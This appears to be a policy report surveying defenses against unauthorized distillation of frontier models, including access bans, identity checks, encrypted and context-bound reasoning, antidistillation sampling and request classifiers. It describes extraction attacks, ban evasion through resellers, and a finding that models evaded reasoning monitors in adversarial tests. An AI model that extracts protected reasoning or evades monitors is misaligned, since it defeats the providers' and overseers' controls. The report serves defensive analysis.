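A company can get around a ban based on location by setting up a subsidiary in a supported country. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) extended the ban to organizations controlled by owners in unsupported regions, wherever the organizations operate. Anthropic argued that the law in those regions can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what its staff would prefer. It also mentioned distillation as one of the uses it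 wanted to prevent.

The rule covers any company that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported regions. Indirect ownership can be hard to calculate. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 percent of a software firm. The Chinese company's share of the software firm is only 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6), but it can outvote the other owners at both levels. The software firm would be excluded under a test based on control, but not under one based only on the Chinese company's share. Anthropic's wording emphasizes control, so the firm is probably ineligible, but a provider would need company records from at least two countries to check its ownership.

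The rule also excludes firms that have nothing to do with AI development, such as a European manufacturer with a Chinese majority owner. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described it as the first public move by a major US AI company to block customers based on foreign ownership, and said it could affect revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars.

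Enforcement has lagged behind the rules. In July 2026, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* cited reports that ByteDance and Ant Financial had reached Claude through overseas subsidiaries and cloud services. In November, Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to cut off Russian-controlled organizations' access to Claude, including those using it through cloud platforms. The independent outlet Meduza noted in *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) that the rule dated from the year before.

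*Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude account bans by the Chinese technology site TMTPost, cites Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing as showing that 5 to 7 percent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have violated its usage policies or commercial terms. TMTPost estimates this revenue at $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. The figure is only a rough guide to how many ineligible customers get through, because it covers violations of every kind, not just use from banned regions, and leaves out customers Anthropic had not caught.

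### Identity checks

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks that organizations had to pass to use its advanced models through the API. An applicant needed a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* sets out the current rules, which differ for individuals and businesses. An individual shows an original, physical ID and may have to take a selfie. A business gives its legal name, address and sometimes a tax or registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. Less sensitive access requires much less. A new API customer must verify a phone number to create a first key, but a new ChatGPT user does not have to verify one, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification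 look like?*

Anthropic began checking identities in April 2026 through an outside company, Persona, which collects and holds users' identity documents and selfies. Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine checks (Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*). In June, a spokesperson said that a planned privacy policy change would affect only a small group of users, whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and would let them appeal (SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026)).

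Wildeford and Bearman argue for light identity checks on API customers, particularly those who buy in large volumes, and compare them to the checks banks make to prevent money laundering. They expect the checks to make unauthorized distillation more expensive. If each of the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure had needed a different person's passport, someone would have had to find that many willing people or obtain that many convincing documents.

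However, a check at sign-up confirms only that a real person opened the account, and that person can still sell it. Checking only large customers also gives people a reason to keep each account small. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account (16 million divided by 24,000), which a programmer with a coding agent could plausibly reach in a few days.

Legitimate users can lose access with little explanation. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (October 2026) collected complaints from people who had uploaded Russian passports. One was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, a supported country. Anthropic closed the account he used for work immediately after he uploaded his passport, two days after charging him for the subscription. Others reported similar problems in Georgia and Armenia.

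Anthropic's list of supported regions does not restrict access by nationality, and the company had not commented on the complaints. Its help page gives "account creation from an unsupported location" as one reason for a ban after verification, which could explain some of the cases if people opened their accounts before they emigrated. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that some Chinese passport holders passed the checks, while one user said they passed on 31 October and lost the account after a second review on 12 November. People chose to post these complaints online, so they show that such bans happen but not how often. Anthropic had published no totals for identity checks or account closures by that date.

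OpenAI's process is also hard to contest. Its staff cannot manually override a result or give details of a decision. Rejected applicants keep any access they already had. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, an applicant described being rejected on the first attempt and asked other users what might have gone wrong. Each person can verify only one account or organization, so a researcher with a university post and a startup may have to choose between them.

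### Usage caps

A usage cap limits how many requests or tokens an account can use in a given period. It does not identify a distiller, but it forces the distiller to use more accounts. If a campaign needs $V$ exchanges and each account can make $c$ of them before it reaches its cap or the provider closes it, the distiller needs $V/c$ accounts. If each account costs $k$ to set up, the total cost of the accounts is

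$$C_{\text{accounts}} = k\,\frac{V}{c}$$

With a cap of 1,000 exchanges per account, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would take 13,000 accounts. At an illustrative $5 per account, that would cost $65,000, which is trivial for an AI company. If identity checks raised the price to $100 per account, the total would be $1.3 million, and halving the cap as well would double it to $2.6 million. Caps and identity checks therefore work much better together than separately, because a cap achieves little when new accounts are nearly free.

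Caps also inconvenience honest customers who use a model heavily. A small company that follows the rules has to slow down or negotiate a higher limit, while a distiller already breaking them can divide its work among thousands of accounts. Caps can't prevent small-scale distillation either. The thousand Gemini traces that improved a Qwen model's mathematics so much would fit within almost any limit a paying customer would accept.

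*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, suggests a more selective approach in which providers look for subscriptions with unusually high usage for their price, new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed, and individual accounts with the traffic of a large business. The agencies report that Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. A flat monthly fee makes this attractive, since a team that uses a subscription around the clock pays the same as someone who uses it for an hour a day.

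### Release to selected customers

The strictest limit is to sell a model only to customers the developer has chosen. OpenAI requires separate approval for some models even after a customer has passed verification. Anthropic runs Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program, for selected organizations and has announced an expansion to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries. With so few customers, a developer can investigate each one and notice changes in how it uses the model.

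Restricted release can at least delay distillation. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model showed that distillers don't wait long once they can reach one. While only selected customers have access to a new model, distillers have to use an older one or another company's.

This protection excludes almost everyone, including small companies with good reasons to want the model. A hospital's software supplier may need help finding security flaws as much as a large bank does, but it is less likely to be chosen as a customer. The developer also gives up most of the sales that would pay for the model, so it has a strong reason to end the restriction eventually.

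### Who can identify the customer

CNAS maps the companies between a developer and the end user of its model. It sorts evidence of distillation into four kinds: what the customer asks, who the customer is, where the request comes from on the network, and how the customer behaves over time. A developer selling directly can see nearly all of this evidence. It sees less as more companies come between it and the customer, and those companies often have less reason to look for distillation.

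| Position in the chain | What it can see of the customer | Reason to act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer selling through its own API | Account, payment, network address, requests and behavior | Strong, because a better rival costs more than the sales are worth |
| Cloud provider hosting the model | The same, while the developer may see little or nothing | Mixed, because it earns money from many developers' models |
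| Commercial routing service | Its own customer's account, which it need not pass on | Weak, because it earns more from more requests |
| Routing software on the user's own servers | No outside company runs it | None |
| Unauthorized reseller | Sometimes everything, sometimes only the sale | None, because its customers pay it to hide them |

Large cloud companies sell access to other developers' models. When a business uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, for example, its requests go to Amazon, which guarantees that it will not share them or the model's answers with the model's developer. Businesses with confidential data value this promise, but it can prevent Anthropic from detecting distillation through Bedrock. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also host models from Chinese companies accused of distillation, so their business depends less on any one American developer keeping its lead.

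Routing services such as OpenRouter give application developers a single connection to many models, so they can switch when one provider has an outage or another offers a better price. But a routing service can use its own credentials with the model's host, which then cannot tell one end user from another, and it can spread one customer's requests over several hosts. The service often has records that would identify the customer, but CNAS notes that it has no obligation to share them. OpenRouter has an optional setting that restricts a user's requests to models whose developers permit distillation, which helps people who want to follow the rules.

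Open-source routing software removes even this intermediary. Users run the software themselves, so no third party holds records that could identify them. The software doesn't hide a user's identity by itself, and many ordinary businesses use it.

### Why resale weakens a regional ban

Resellers, which CNAS calls transfer stations, sell access to people the developer has refused. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., 2026) describes about six of these businesses in one Beijing office building. They forward customers' requests to Claude and ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad, advertise openly, and take payment in yuan. One seller of Claude access has made more than 50,000 transactions, according to CNAS, and another business lists banned accounts as an ordinary operating expense.

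A regional ban relies on evidence of who the customer is and where they are, but a reseller substitutes its own account and location. The developer still sees each request but may be unable to connect it to others from the same customer. Resellers also mix distillation requests with ordinary ones for translation or code. Wildeford and Bearman add that resellers are paid by usage, so a distiller is a particularly good customer. Closing accounts raises a reseller's costs, but the reseller can pass these on as long as customers accept its prices.

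The ban creates much of the demand for resale. Most of a reseller's customers may just want a good chatbot or coding tool, and CNAS says this broad customer base sustains the infrastructure that distillers use. Selling directly to individuals in China would take away some of the resellers' business and some of the ordinary traffic that hides distillation. But it would let a Chinese laboratory's employees open accounts without a reseller, and Anthropic's objection to serving companies subject to Chinese law would remain. Direct sales would help only if providers were much better at identifying distillers by their behavior than by their location.

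Moonshot's reported switch to Google and Meta models suggests that access limits can at least force a determined developer to change suppliers.

### Misuse against easy access

Toner told the Senate that the central difficulty is a trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to use. She warned that many measures against distillation would probably also flag legitimate activity and create barriers to normal business, and that some could make American companies less competitive.

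Sign-up checks are easiest for the customers with the most resources. A large company can have its lawyers assemble registration documents once and spread the cost over thousands of employees. A student trying out an idea may give up when asked for a passport, and a two-person firm may lose a week of work to a mistaken rejection. A well-funded distiller is more like the large company, since it can pay someone else to deal with the checks. Beyond a certain point, stricter checks are therefore likely to exclude more legitimate users but few additional distillers.

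Toner's testimony also offers an argument for identity checks. She treats distillation as one kind of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and scams, and favors measures that also help against other threats. An identity check that only slightly inconveniences a distiller may still be worthwhile if it helps keep out banned scammers. The argument is stronger for checks on heavy usage and on access to powerful models than for requiring a passport from every new user.

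### Outside safety researchers

Safety researchers can easily look like distillers. To test whether a model's refusals are reliable, a researcher may send thousands of slightly different prompts, ask the model to explain its reasoning and repeat the test on several companies' models. A distiller might do the same, and some researchers also distill models for their own studies.

Developers offer some researchers special access, but fraud has made it harder to get. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. A professor can usually prove a university affiliation, but an independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them, and one living in an unsupported country is ineligible regardless of credentials.

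Under restricted release, researchers who are not among the selected customers cannot test the model at all. Developers are most likely to restrict the models they consider most dangerous, so outsiders have the least evidence about the models that most need independent testing. Toner suggests that outside auditors could work inside a company's facilities under a confidentiality agreement. An auditor could then examine a model closely without the company opening it to thousands of accounts. However, the agreement may limit what the auditor can publish, and the company decides whom to admit unless the law requires an audit.

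## Hiding or altering what a model returns

Developers also try to make a model's answers less useful to distillers who get past the access limits. They withhold part of the output, encrypt the model's reasoning so that only their own servers can read it, or change the text so that a student model learns less from it. These measures affect every customer, because a developer cannot tell in advance which accounts belong to distillers.

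### Token probabilities

Early commercial APIs returned some of a model's token probabilities on request, and customers used them to judge the model's confidence or rank possible answers. A distiller could also train another model on these probabilities, much as Hinton and colleagues did.

The probabilities also gave away part of the model itself, as Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A model's last layer turns an internal list of $d$ numbers, $h$, into a raw score for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

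$$z = W h$$

$W$ is a matrix of weights with $V$ rows and $d$ columns, where $V$ is usually many times larger than $d$. The list of scores therefore lies in a $d$-dimensional space whatever the prompt, and a large enough collection of these lists reveals $d$ and then $W$ itself, up to a change of coordinates. For less than $20 in API fees, the researchers recovered $W$ from two small OpenAI models and found that $d$ was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

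One layer is a small part of a model and cannot run without the rest, but the result was still embarrassing. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that many providers have since restricted access to probabilities because of the risk of extraction. Distillers can still train on the text, and honest customers have lost a useful measure of the model's confidence.

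### Reasoning summaries

Reasoning traces are now more valuable to a distiller than probabilities. In both Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiments, student models learned more from full traces than from summaries. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), gives OpenAI's scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers. When both students could reason at great length, the one trained on full traces scored 36.0 percent and the one trained on summaries 26.2 percent. When both were limited to about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored higher, at 18.0 percent compared with 13.6 percent. Full traces may therefore mainly teach a student to use long reasoning well.

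Libon and colleagues report that OpenAI shows only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning and that Anthropic does the same for Claude 4. A customer might learn from a summary that the model identified a possible date-handling error, ruled out the database and chose to change one function. The customer would not see the failed attempts and small calculations that led to that choice.

The model still needs the full trace. A coding agent may call dozens of tools during one task, and it works better if it can build on its reasoning from before each call. But the model retains nothing between requests, so the customer has to send the earlier reasoning back each time. Anthropic therefore returns its models' reasoning encrypted, in what it calls thinking blocks. The customer's software can't read these blocks, but it stores them and sends them back with the next request. Anthropic's servers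 then decrypt them for the model.

### Tying reasoning to its conversation

Encryption keeps customers from reading a thinking block but does not control where they send it. OpenAI said in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that operators had extracted protected reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the model, partly by reusing encrypted reasoning outside the conversation that produced it. The company said they had not broken the encryption, compromised a database or reached stored conversations. According to 日本時事新聞, more than 4,000 users made 16,000 such extraction attempts, whether or not they succeeded, on 24 and 25 July 2026.

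Both companies now make a piece of reasoning usable only in its original setting. Anthropic's version, called preserved thinking, ties a thinking block to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the tool definitions and every earlier message, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. Blocks from Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 also work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.

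A provider can enforce such a rule with standard cryptography. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint. When the model finishes the reasoning $r_k$ for turn $k$, the server encrypts it together with a fingerprint of the conversation up to that point:

$$b_k = \mathrm{Enc}_K\big(r_k,\; H(s, t, m_1, \ldots, m_{k-1}),\; a\big)$$

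Here $K$ is the provider's secret key, $s$ the system prompt, $t$ the tool definitions, $m_1$ to $m_{k-1}$ the earlier messages and $a$ the account. When block $b_k$ comes back, the server decrypts it and calculates a new fingerprint from the conversation that arrived with it. If the fingerprints or the accounts differ, the server does not pass the reasoning to the model. This scheme is generic, and the companies' own systems may differ in detail.

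When there is a mismatch, Anthropic's API returns an error, though developers can choose to have the affected blocks dropped so that the request goes through, according to an Anthropic help page. OpenAI's API for GPT-6.2 automatically discards any reasoning that follows an edited message. OpenAI also prevents its older, less protected models from reading the reasoning of newer ones.

Honest developers have good reasons to edit a conversation. An agent that works for hours can reach the limit of how much text its model can take in, so its software replaces old messages with a summary or shortens long tool results. Either change breaks the link to later reasoning. The model then has to think the problem through again, which adds cost and delay and can make the answer worse, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI recommends only adding to the end of a conversation, and offers a tool for shortening one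 without losing the reasoning that follows.

A developer who follows this advice may lose little beyond the time spent rewriting the software, but will depend more on the provider's tools. Anthropic's account check could disrupt routing services that spread one customer's requests over several unlinked accounts, because a block from one account will not work in another.

### OpenAI's extraction test

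OpenAI tested its defenses by having six AI models try to extract reasoning from its own models. The attacking models saw only what an outside user would see and changed their approach based on the answers they got.

| Target of the attack | Average success against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards | Average success against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier turn | 54.0% | 0.2% |
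| Reasoning from the current turn | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The attackers' success rate fell by a factor of 270 for reasoning from earlier turns and about 25 for reasoning from the current turn. If each of the 16,000 requests in July had been an independent attempt to extract reasoning from earlier turns, about 8,600 would have succeeded at the old rate and about 32 at the new one. Even a thousand traces can help train a student model, so this difference could decide whether a campaign is worth running. At the new rate for the current turn, 16,000 attempts would still yield about 144 traces.

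The model and the safeguards both changed between the two columns, so the test cannot show how much binding contributed. OpenAI had also trained the newer model to refuse such requests and added classifiers that check inputs and outputs. The averages may hide one attacker that did much better than the others. The attackers were six models, and a well-paid human team with months to work might find something they did not.

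The test also covered only the extraction of hidden reasoning. A distiller can still train on the answers, code and summaries that GPT-6.2 Astra gives to any customer. OpenAI's report gives no figure for how often the new safeguards block legitimate requests, whereas Anthropic puts its own rate below 0.1 percent. A model could do very well on this test by refusing every question about its reasoning, but that would frustrate many customers.

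Anthropic's figures are a useful complement because they come from real traffic. The company reported that distillers extracted 90 to 99 percent fewer reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). That figure counts only the extraction Anthropic recognizes on its own platform, and excludes the cloud companies that also sell Claude. Still, both companies' results make it likely that distillers now get far fewer full traces than they did in July.

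### Outputs that teach less

Some researchers would leave the reasoning visible but make it bad training material. The provider looks for a way of answering, $\phi$, that leaves a student trained on the answers with the highest possible loss $\ell$ on the tasks the distiller cares about, while the answers remain useful to customers:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \ell\big(\theta(\phi)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(\phi) \ge U_0 - \delta$$

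$$\theta(\phi) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second line describes the student's ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text, which produces the weights $\theta(\phi)$. $U$ measures how useful the answers are, $U_0$ is its value without the defense, and $\delta$ is the largest drop in usefulness the provider will accept. Solving this exactly would require training a new student for every possible way of answering, so each method uses an approximation.

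Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change the teacher's choice of tokens as it writes. They use a small model that the provider owns as a stand-in for the unknown student. If the stand-in took one training step on a token $v$, its weights would move in the direction that makes $v$ more likely, and its loss on the tasks would change by approximately

$$\Delta\ell(v) \approx \eta\,\big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta),\; \nabla \log q_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<j}) \big\rangle$$

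where $\eta$ is the size of the step. A positive value means that learning this token would make the student worse. Calculating the second gradient for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow, but the inner product is also the rate at which $\log q_\theta(v)$ changes when the weights move along $\nabla \ell$. The method therefore compares two copies of the stand-in, one of them shifted slightly in that direction:

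$$\delta(v) = \frac{\log q_{\theta + \epsilon \nabla \ell}(v \mid x, y_{<j}) - \log q_{\theta}(v \mid x, y_{<j})}{\epsilon}$$

The provider calculates $\nabla \ell$ once in advance and then needs only two runs of the small model for each token. The teacher draws its next token from

$$\tilde{p}(v) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\log p(v \mid x, y_{<j})}{T} + \lambda\,\delta(v)\right)$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary sampling at temperature $T$. As $\lambda$ increases, harmful tokens and mistakes by the teacher both become more likely.

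The method substantially reduces the quality of the teacher's answers. Libon and colleagues, who used it as a case study, report that on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it reduced the student's accuracy by about 40 percent and the teacher's by 20 percent. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, a member of the team described a setting at which the teacher solved 80 percent of the problems and the student's accuracy fell from 62 percent to about 45. The traces looked mostly reasonable, but computer codes would appear in a word problem about middle-school students and their money. Few customers would pay for a model that had been made noticeably worse at arithmetic to hinder a competitor.

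In *DOGe* (2025), Li and colleagues instead change the teacher itself by retraining only its last layer. One part of the loss keeps the answers correct, and another makes the text misleading to a student. The altered layer replaces the old one, so answering a question takes no extra computation. They reported that the teacher kept its performance while the students' performance fell sharply.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma et al., 2026) presents methods for altering a teacher model's reasoning after the teacher has produced it. The simplest method instructs a language model to rewrite the reasoning while preserving the correct answer. Ma and colleagues reported that this made the reasoning much less useful for training and maintained or even improved the teacher's accuracy.

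These claims of little or no harm refer to the accuracy of the final answer. Altering the trace still harms someone who reads it to check the model's work, because the text is no longer the reasoning that led to the answer. An honest summary would probably serve this reader better than a full-length trace altered to mislead. Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, try to make such changes harder to detect, which would help against a suspicious distiller but also make it harder for a customer to know that the text has changed.

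The methods also have limited use for companies that already hide their models' reasoning traces. Users of these models see mostly the answer, and the provider cannot change much in a correct program or a legal summary without damaging it. The methods would be more useful to a provider that wanted to keep showing its models' reasoning.

Providers have already tried some such deception. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showed that the API silently added definitions of nonexistent tools to some sessions. These definitions would presumably interfere with training a student model on records of those sessions.

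### Independent tests of altered outputs

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared nine defenses under the same conditions. The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the student was an older Qwen model half that size. Jiang collected the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts on mathematics, programming and general instructions, applied one defense at a time to those same answers, and trained a new student on each version. For each test, the effectiveness of distillation is the ratio

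$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{\text{score of the student trained on defended answers}}{\text{score of the student trained on undefended answers}}$$

A value of 1 means the defense achieved nothing. A second measure, the harm to customers, is the proportion by which the defense lowers the teacher's own score.

Three of the nine versions had another model paraphrase the answers, lightly, moderately or heavily. Three replaced 5, 15 or 30 percent of the answers with plausible wrong ones, and two cut answers off at 512 or 1,024 tokens. The last removed the reasoning and left only the final result.

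Three tests of each defense gave 27 ratios, 26 of them between 0.930 and 1.026. The exception was on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, where the student trained on answers with the reasoning removed solved 31.4 percent, compared with 67.8 percent for the student trained on undefended answers. Removing the reasoning did not make the student worse at programming, probably because a program already contains much of the reasoning behind it.

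Heavy paraphrasing slightly raised the student's mathematics score, to 69.4 percent. When 30 percent of the answers were wrong, the student's conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but its programming score rose from 91.5 to 93.9 percent. The increases amount to only eight of 500 mathematics problems and four of 164 programming problems, too few to be worth explaining. Giving wrong answers would have misled three customers in ten while barely affecting the student's mathematics and programming.

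Jiang concludes that defenses of this kind are generally insufficient to prevent distillation. The study used a simple distiller who asks each question once and trains on whatever answer comes back, so more careful distillers would presumably do at least as well. But the results may understate how well the defenses work, because the student was already capable and none of the ten training runs shows how it performed before training on the teacher's answers. If it had little to learn from this teacher, the ratios would be close to 1 however good the defenses were. The teacher and student also came from the same family of models.

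The 31.4 percent figure also doesn't show what commercial summaries would achieve, because Jiang removed the explanation that a customer would normally see in the answer. Removing it may have trained the student to guess without working anything out, whereas a summary leaves the explanation in place. Anthropic's comparison of students trained on summaries with students trained on full traces is a better guide to what summaries withhold.

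*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten defenses, including antidistillation sampling, DOGe and trace rewriting, which DistillGuard did not include. These three try to make the student worse. The other seven detect suspicious queries, mark the text so that a developer can later recognize a student trained on it, or examine a finished model for signs of its origin.

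The researchers tested the defenses against six distillation methods. Some fine-tune the student on the teacher's text, as Kim and Rush did, while others train it to prefer the teacher's answers to its own or use a discriminator to compare the two. In the defense experiments, the teacher was a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and the student had 7 billion. For each pairing of defense and method, the researchers trained one student on the original answers and another on the altered ones. They kept the questions and training method the same so that the difference between the students reflected the defense.

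In the benchmark, a defense's effectiveness depended on how the distiller trained the student. This is a problem for the three methods that alter the text, because a provider seldom knows how a rival will train on it. However, the benchmark normally allowed 1,000 questions, while the campaigns Anthropic reported involved millions of exchanges.

Libon and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a defense works should first state how many total requests the distiller can make, how many different prompts it has, and which API features it can use. Requests and prompts need separate limits because a good new prompt is expensive to write, while reusing an existing one takes only another request. The API features matter because a defense that works when an API returns only text may fail when the API offers more.

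Most academic evaluations have tested only distillers who ask each question once. Libon and colleagues point out that in other areas of machine learning, defenses that passed tests against fixed attackers later failed against adaptive ones, and they worry that regulators and lawyers will rely on protection that does not exist. OpenAI's extraction test is stronger in this respect than most of the academic work because its attackers adapted, but a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts a real campaign could make.

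### What customers lose

Customers pay for hidden reasoning even though they cannot read it. In its fast mode, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $80 per million output tokens and $16 per million input tokens, so 50,000 tokens of hidden reasoning would add $4 to the bill. If the customer's software sent all of it back with the next request, that would add another $0.80 before any discount for repeated text, because Anthropic bills usable thinking blocks as input. The customer can judge whether the answer was worth the money but cannot see whether the model used those tokens to work on the problem or just repeated itself.

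O'Shei considers the loss of warning more serious. An agent's reasoning often gives the first sign that it has stopped following instructions, and someone who can read that reasoning may be able to stop the agent before it deletes a database. O'Shei admits that reasoning traces are not always reliable but argues that hiding them lets a faulty process run longer before anyone notices.

Hiding a model's reasoning also makes it harder to work out why an error happened. The security blogger Patrick McCanna looked for Claude's reasoning in the logs that Claude Code had saved on his computer and found a 600-character signature with no text. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* (2026), he warns companies to consider this before they promise anyone an audit trail. Companies can still record what an agent received, what it returned and which actions it took. These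 records would show, for example, that an agent deleted the wrong file, but perhaps not why, which a programmer needs to know to prevent it from happening again.

A good summary can partly address this complaint by showing that the agent misunderstood the task or mistook a test server for the real one, and most people would not read 50,000 tokens of reasoning anyway. But the program that writes the summary may omit the step that went wrong, and the customer has no original to compare it with. A provider can also stop showing summaries. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a user on OpenAI's developer forum complained that the company's coding agent, Codex, had stopped showing them on 9 July 2026, while the paid API continued to provide them.

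Hiding a model's traces also deprives researchers of material. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that prominent early research into reasoning was built on Gemini's traces before Google hid them.

A provider that hides a trace from customers can still monitor all of it. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls keeping its models' reasoning open to monitoring a core research goal. It had seen no evidence that the models hide reasoning inside ordinary text, but it found that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to try.

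This monitoring protects against some of the worst outcomes, such as an agent planning to attack another company's systems, but it is a poor substitute for the customer's own checks on ordinary mistakes. OpenAI's monitors lack information that the customer has, such as that it never changes its payroll software on a Friday, or which of two similarly named folders an accountant meant. The customer also suffers the consequences when an agent gets these things wrong.

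Developers could show full traces to customers they have investigated. McCanna says Anthropic already makes them available under an enterprise agreement. But each customer given access adds another way the traces could leak.

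## Monitoring traffic for signs of distillation

When a provider hides a model's reasoning, a distiller can still collect the model's answers. But this requires sending requests, which the provider can study. Anthropic explained in February that a distiller's prompt may look harmless until the provider sees it alongside similar prompts from many accounts. OpenAI's November overview of its defenses treats protecting individual requests and investigating coordinated campaigns as separate tasks.

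### What a provider can observe

CNAS distinguishes four kinds of evidence of distillation. Distillers can partly hide each kind, and honest customers can produce each kind by accident.

| Signal | What a provider can look for | How a distiller can hide it | An honest customer who may look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Bulk requests to write training examples or reasoning, clean data or grade answers | Rewording the requests | A teacher producing hundreds of exercises |
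| Identity | Account age, email, billing address, payment method, signs that someone else is using the account | Buying accounts from other people | A new company paying with its founder's card |
| Network | Internet address, type of connection, mismatch with the registered location | Sending requests through servers or home connections elsewhere | An employee who is traveling |
| Behavior | Request volume, one template across many accounts, a quick switch to a new model | Mixing in ordinary traffic from many users | A company that runs the same tests every night |

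The prompt is the hardest signal to hide because it has to reach the model, even through a reseller. However, it may look ordinary. When Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude, it sent the kind of prompts people write to any chatbot.

One standard way to combine signals starts with the odds that an account belongs to a distiller ($D$) rather than an honest customer ($H$), and multiplies them by a ratio for each signal $s_i$:

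$$\frac{P(D \mid s_1,\ldots,s_n)}{P(H \mid s_1,\ldots,s_n)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(H)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(s_i \mid D)}{P(s_i \mid H)}$$

Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, so the odds are 1 to 999. Distillers' accounts might be 5 times as likely as others to be new, 10 times as likely to have a mismatched location, and 100 times as likely to use a template that appears in hundreds of other accounts. The odds that an account with all three signals belongs to a distiller are about 5 to 1, or a probability of 83 percent. A provider might ask for identity documents at that point and close the account only at much higher odds.

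The formula assumes that the signals are independent within each group, but often they are not. Someone who has just moved abroad may have a new account and a mismatched location for the same innocent reason, yet the formula counts them as separate evidence.

### Classifiers for individual requests

A provider can use a classifier to look for extraction as it happens. The classifier is a model trained to separate extraction attempts from other requests. A good one is expensive to run on all traffic. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, which concerns misuse in general, describes a classifier that examined both sides of a conversation. It more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks by human testers, but increased computing costs by 50 percent.

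Anthropic's solution was to screen all traffic with a classifier that uses little compute and send only what it flagged to a more accurate one that uses more. The first classifier can wrongly flag more requests because a flag leads only to a second check, which the customer never notices. Suppose the first classifier flags 98 percent of extraction attempts and 5 percent of harmless requests, and the second flags 97 percent of the attempts it receives and 2 percent of the harmless requests. Together they catch about 95 percent of attempts (0.98 × 0.97) and wrongly flag 0.1 percent of harmless requests (0.05 × 0.02), while the second classifier examines only about one request in twenty.

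Anthropic's distillation classifier also has two stages. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that it wrongly flags less than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. Anthropic says this false positive rate is close to the standard of the safeguards that keep Claude from helping to develop biological weapons. The company uses the classifier on its main commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

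### How often a flag is wrong

Even a false positive rate of 0.1 percent can produce many false alarms, because a provider receives so many honest requests. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is an extraction attempt. Its detector catches 95 percent of the attempts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other requests.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction attempts | 10,000 | 9,500 |
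| Other requests | 9,990,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 19,490 |

About half the flags (51 percent) are wrong. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are extraction attempts, $t$ the share of attempts the detector catches and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

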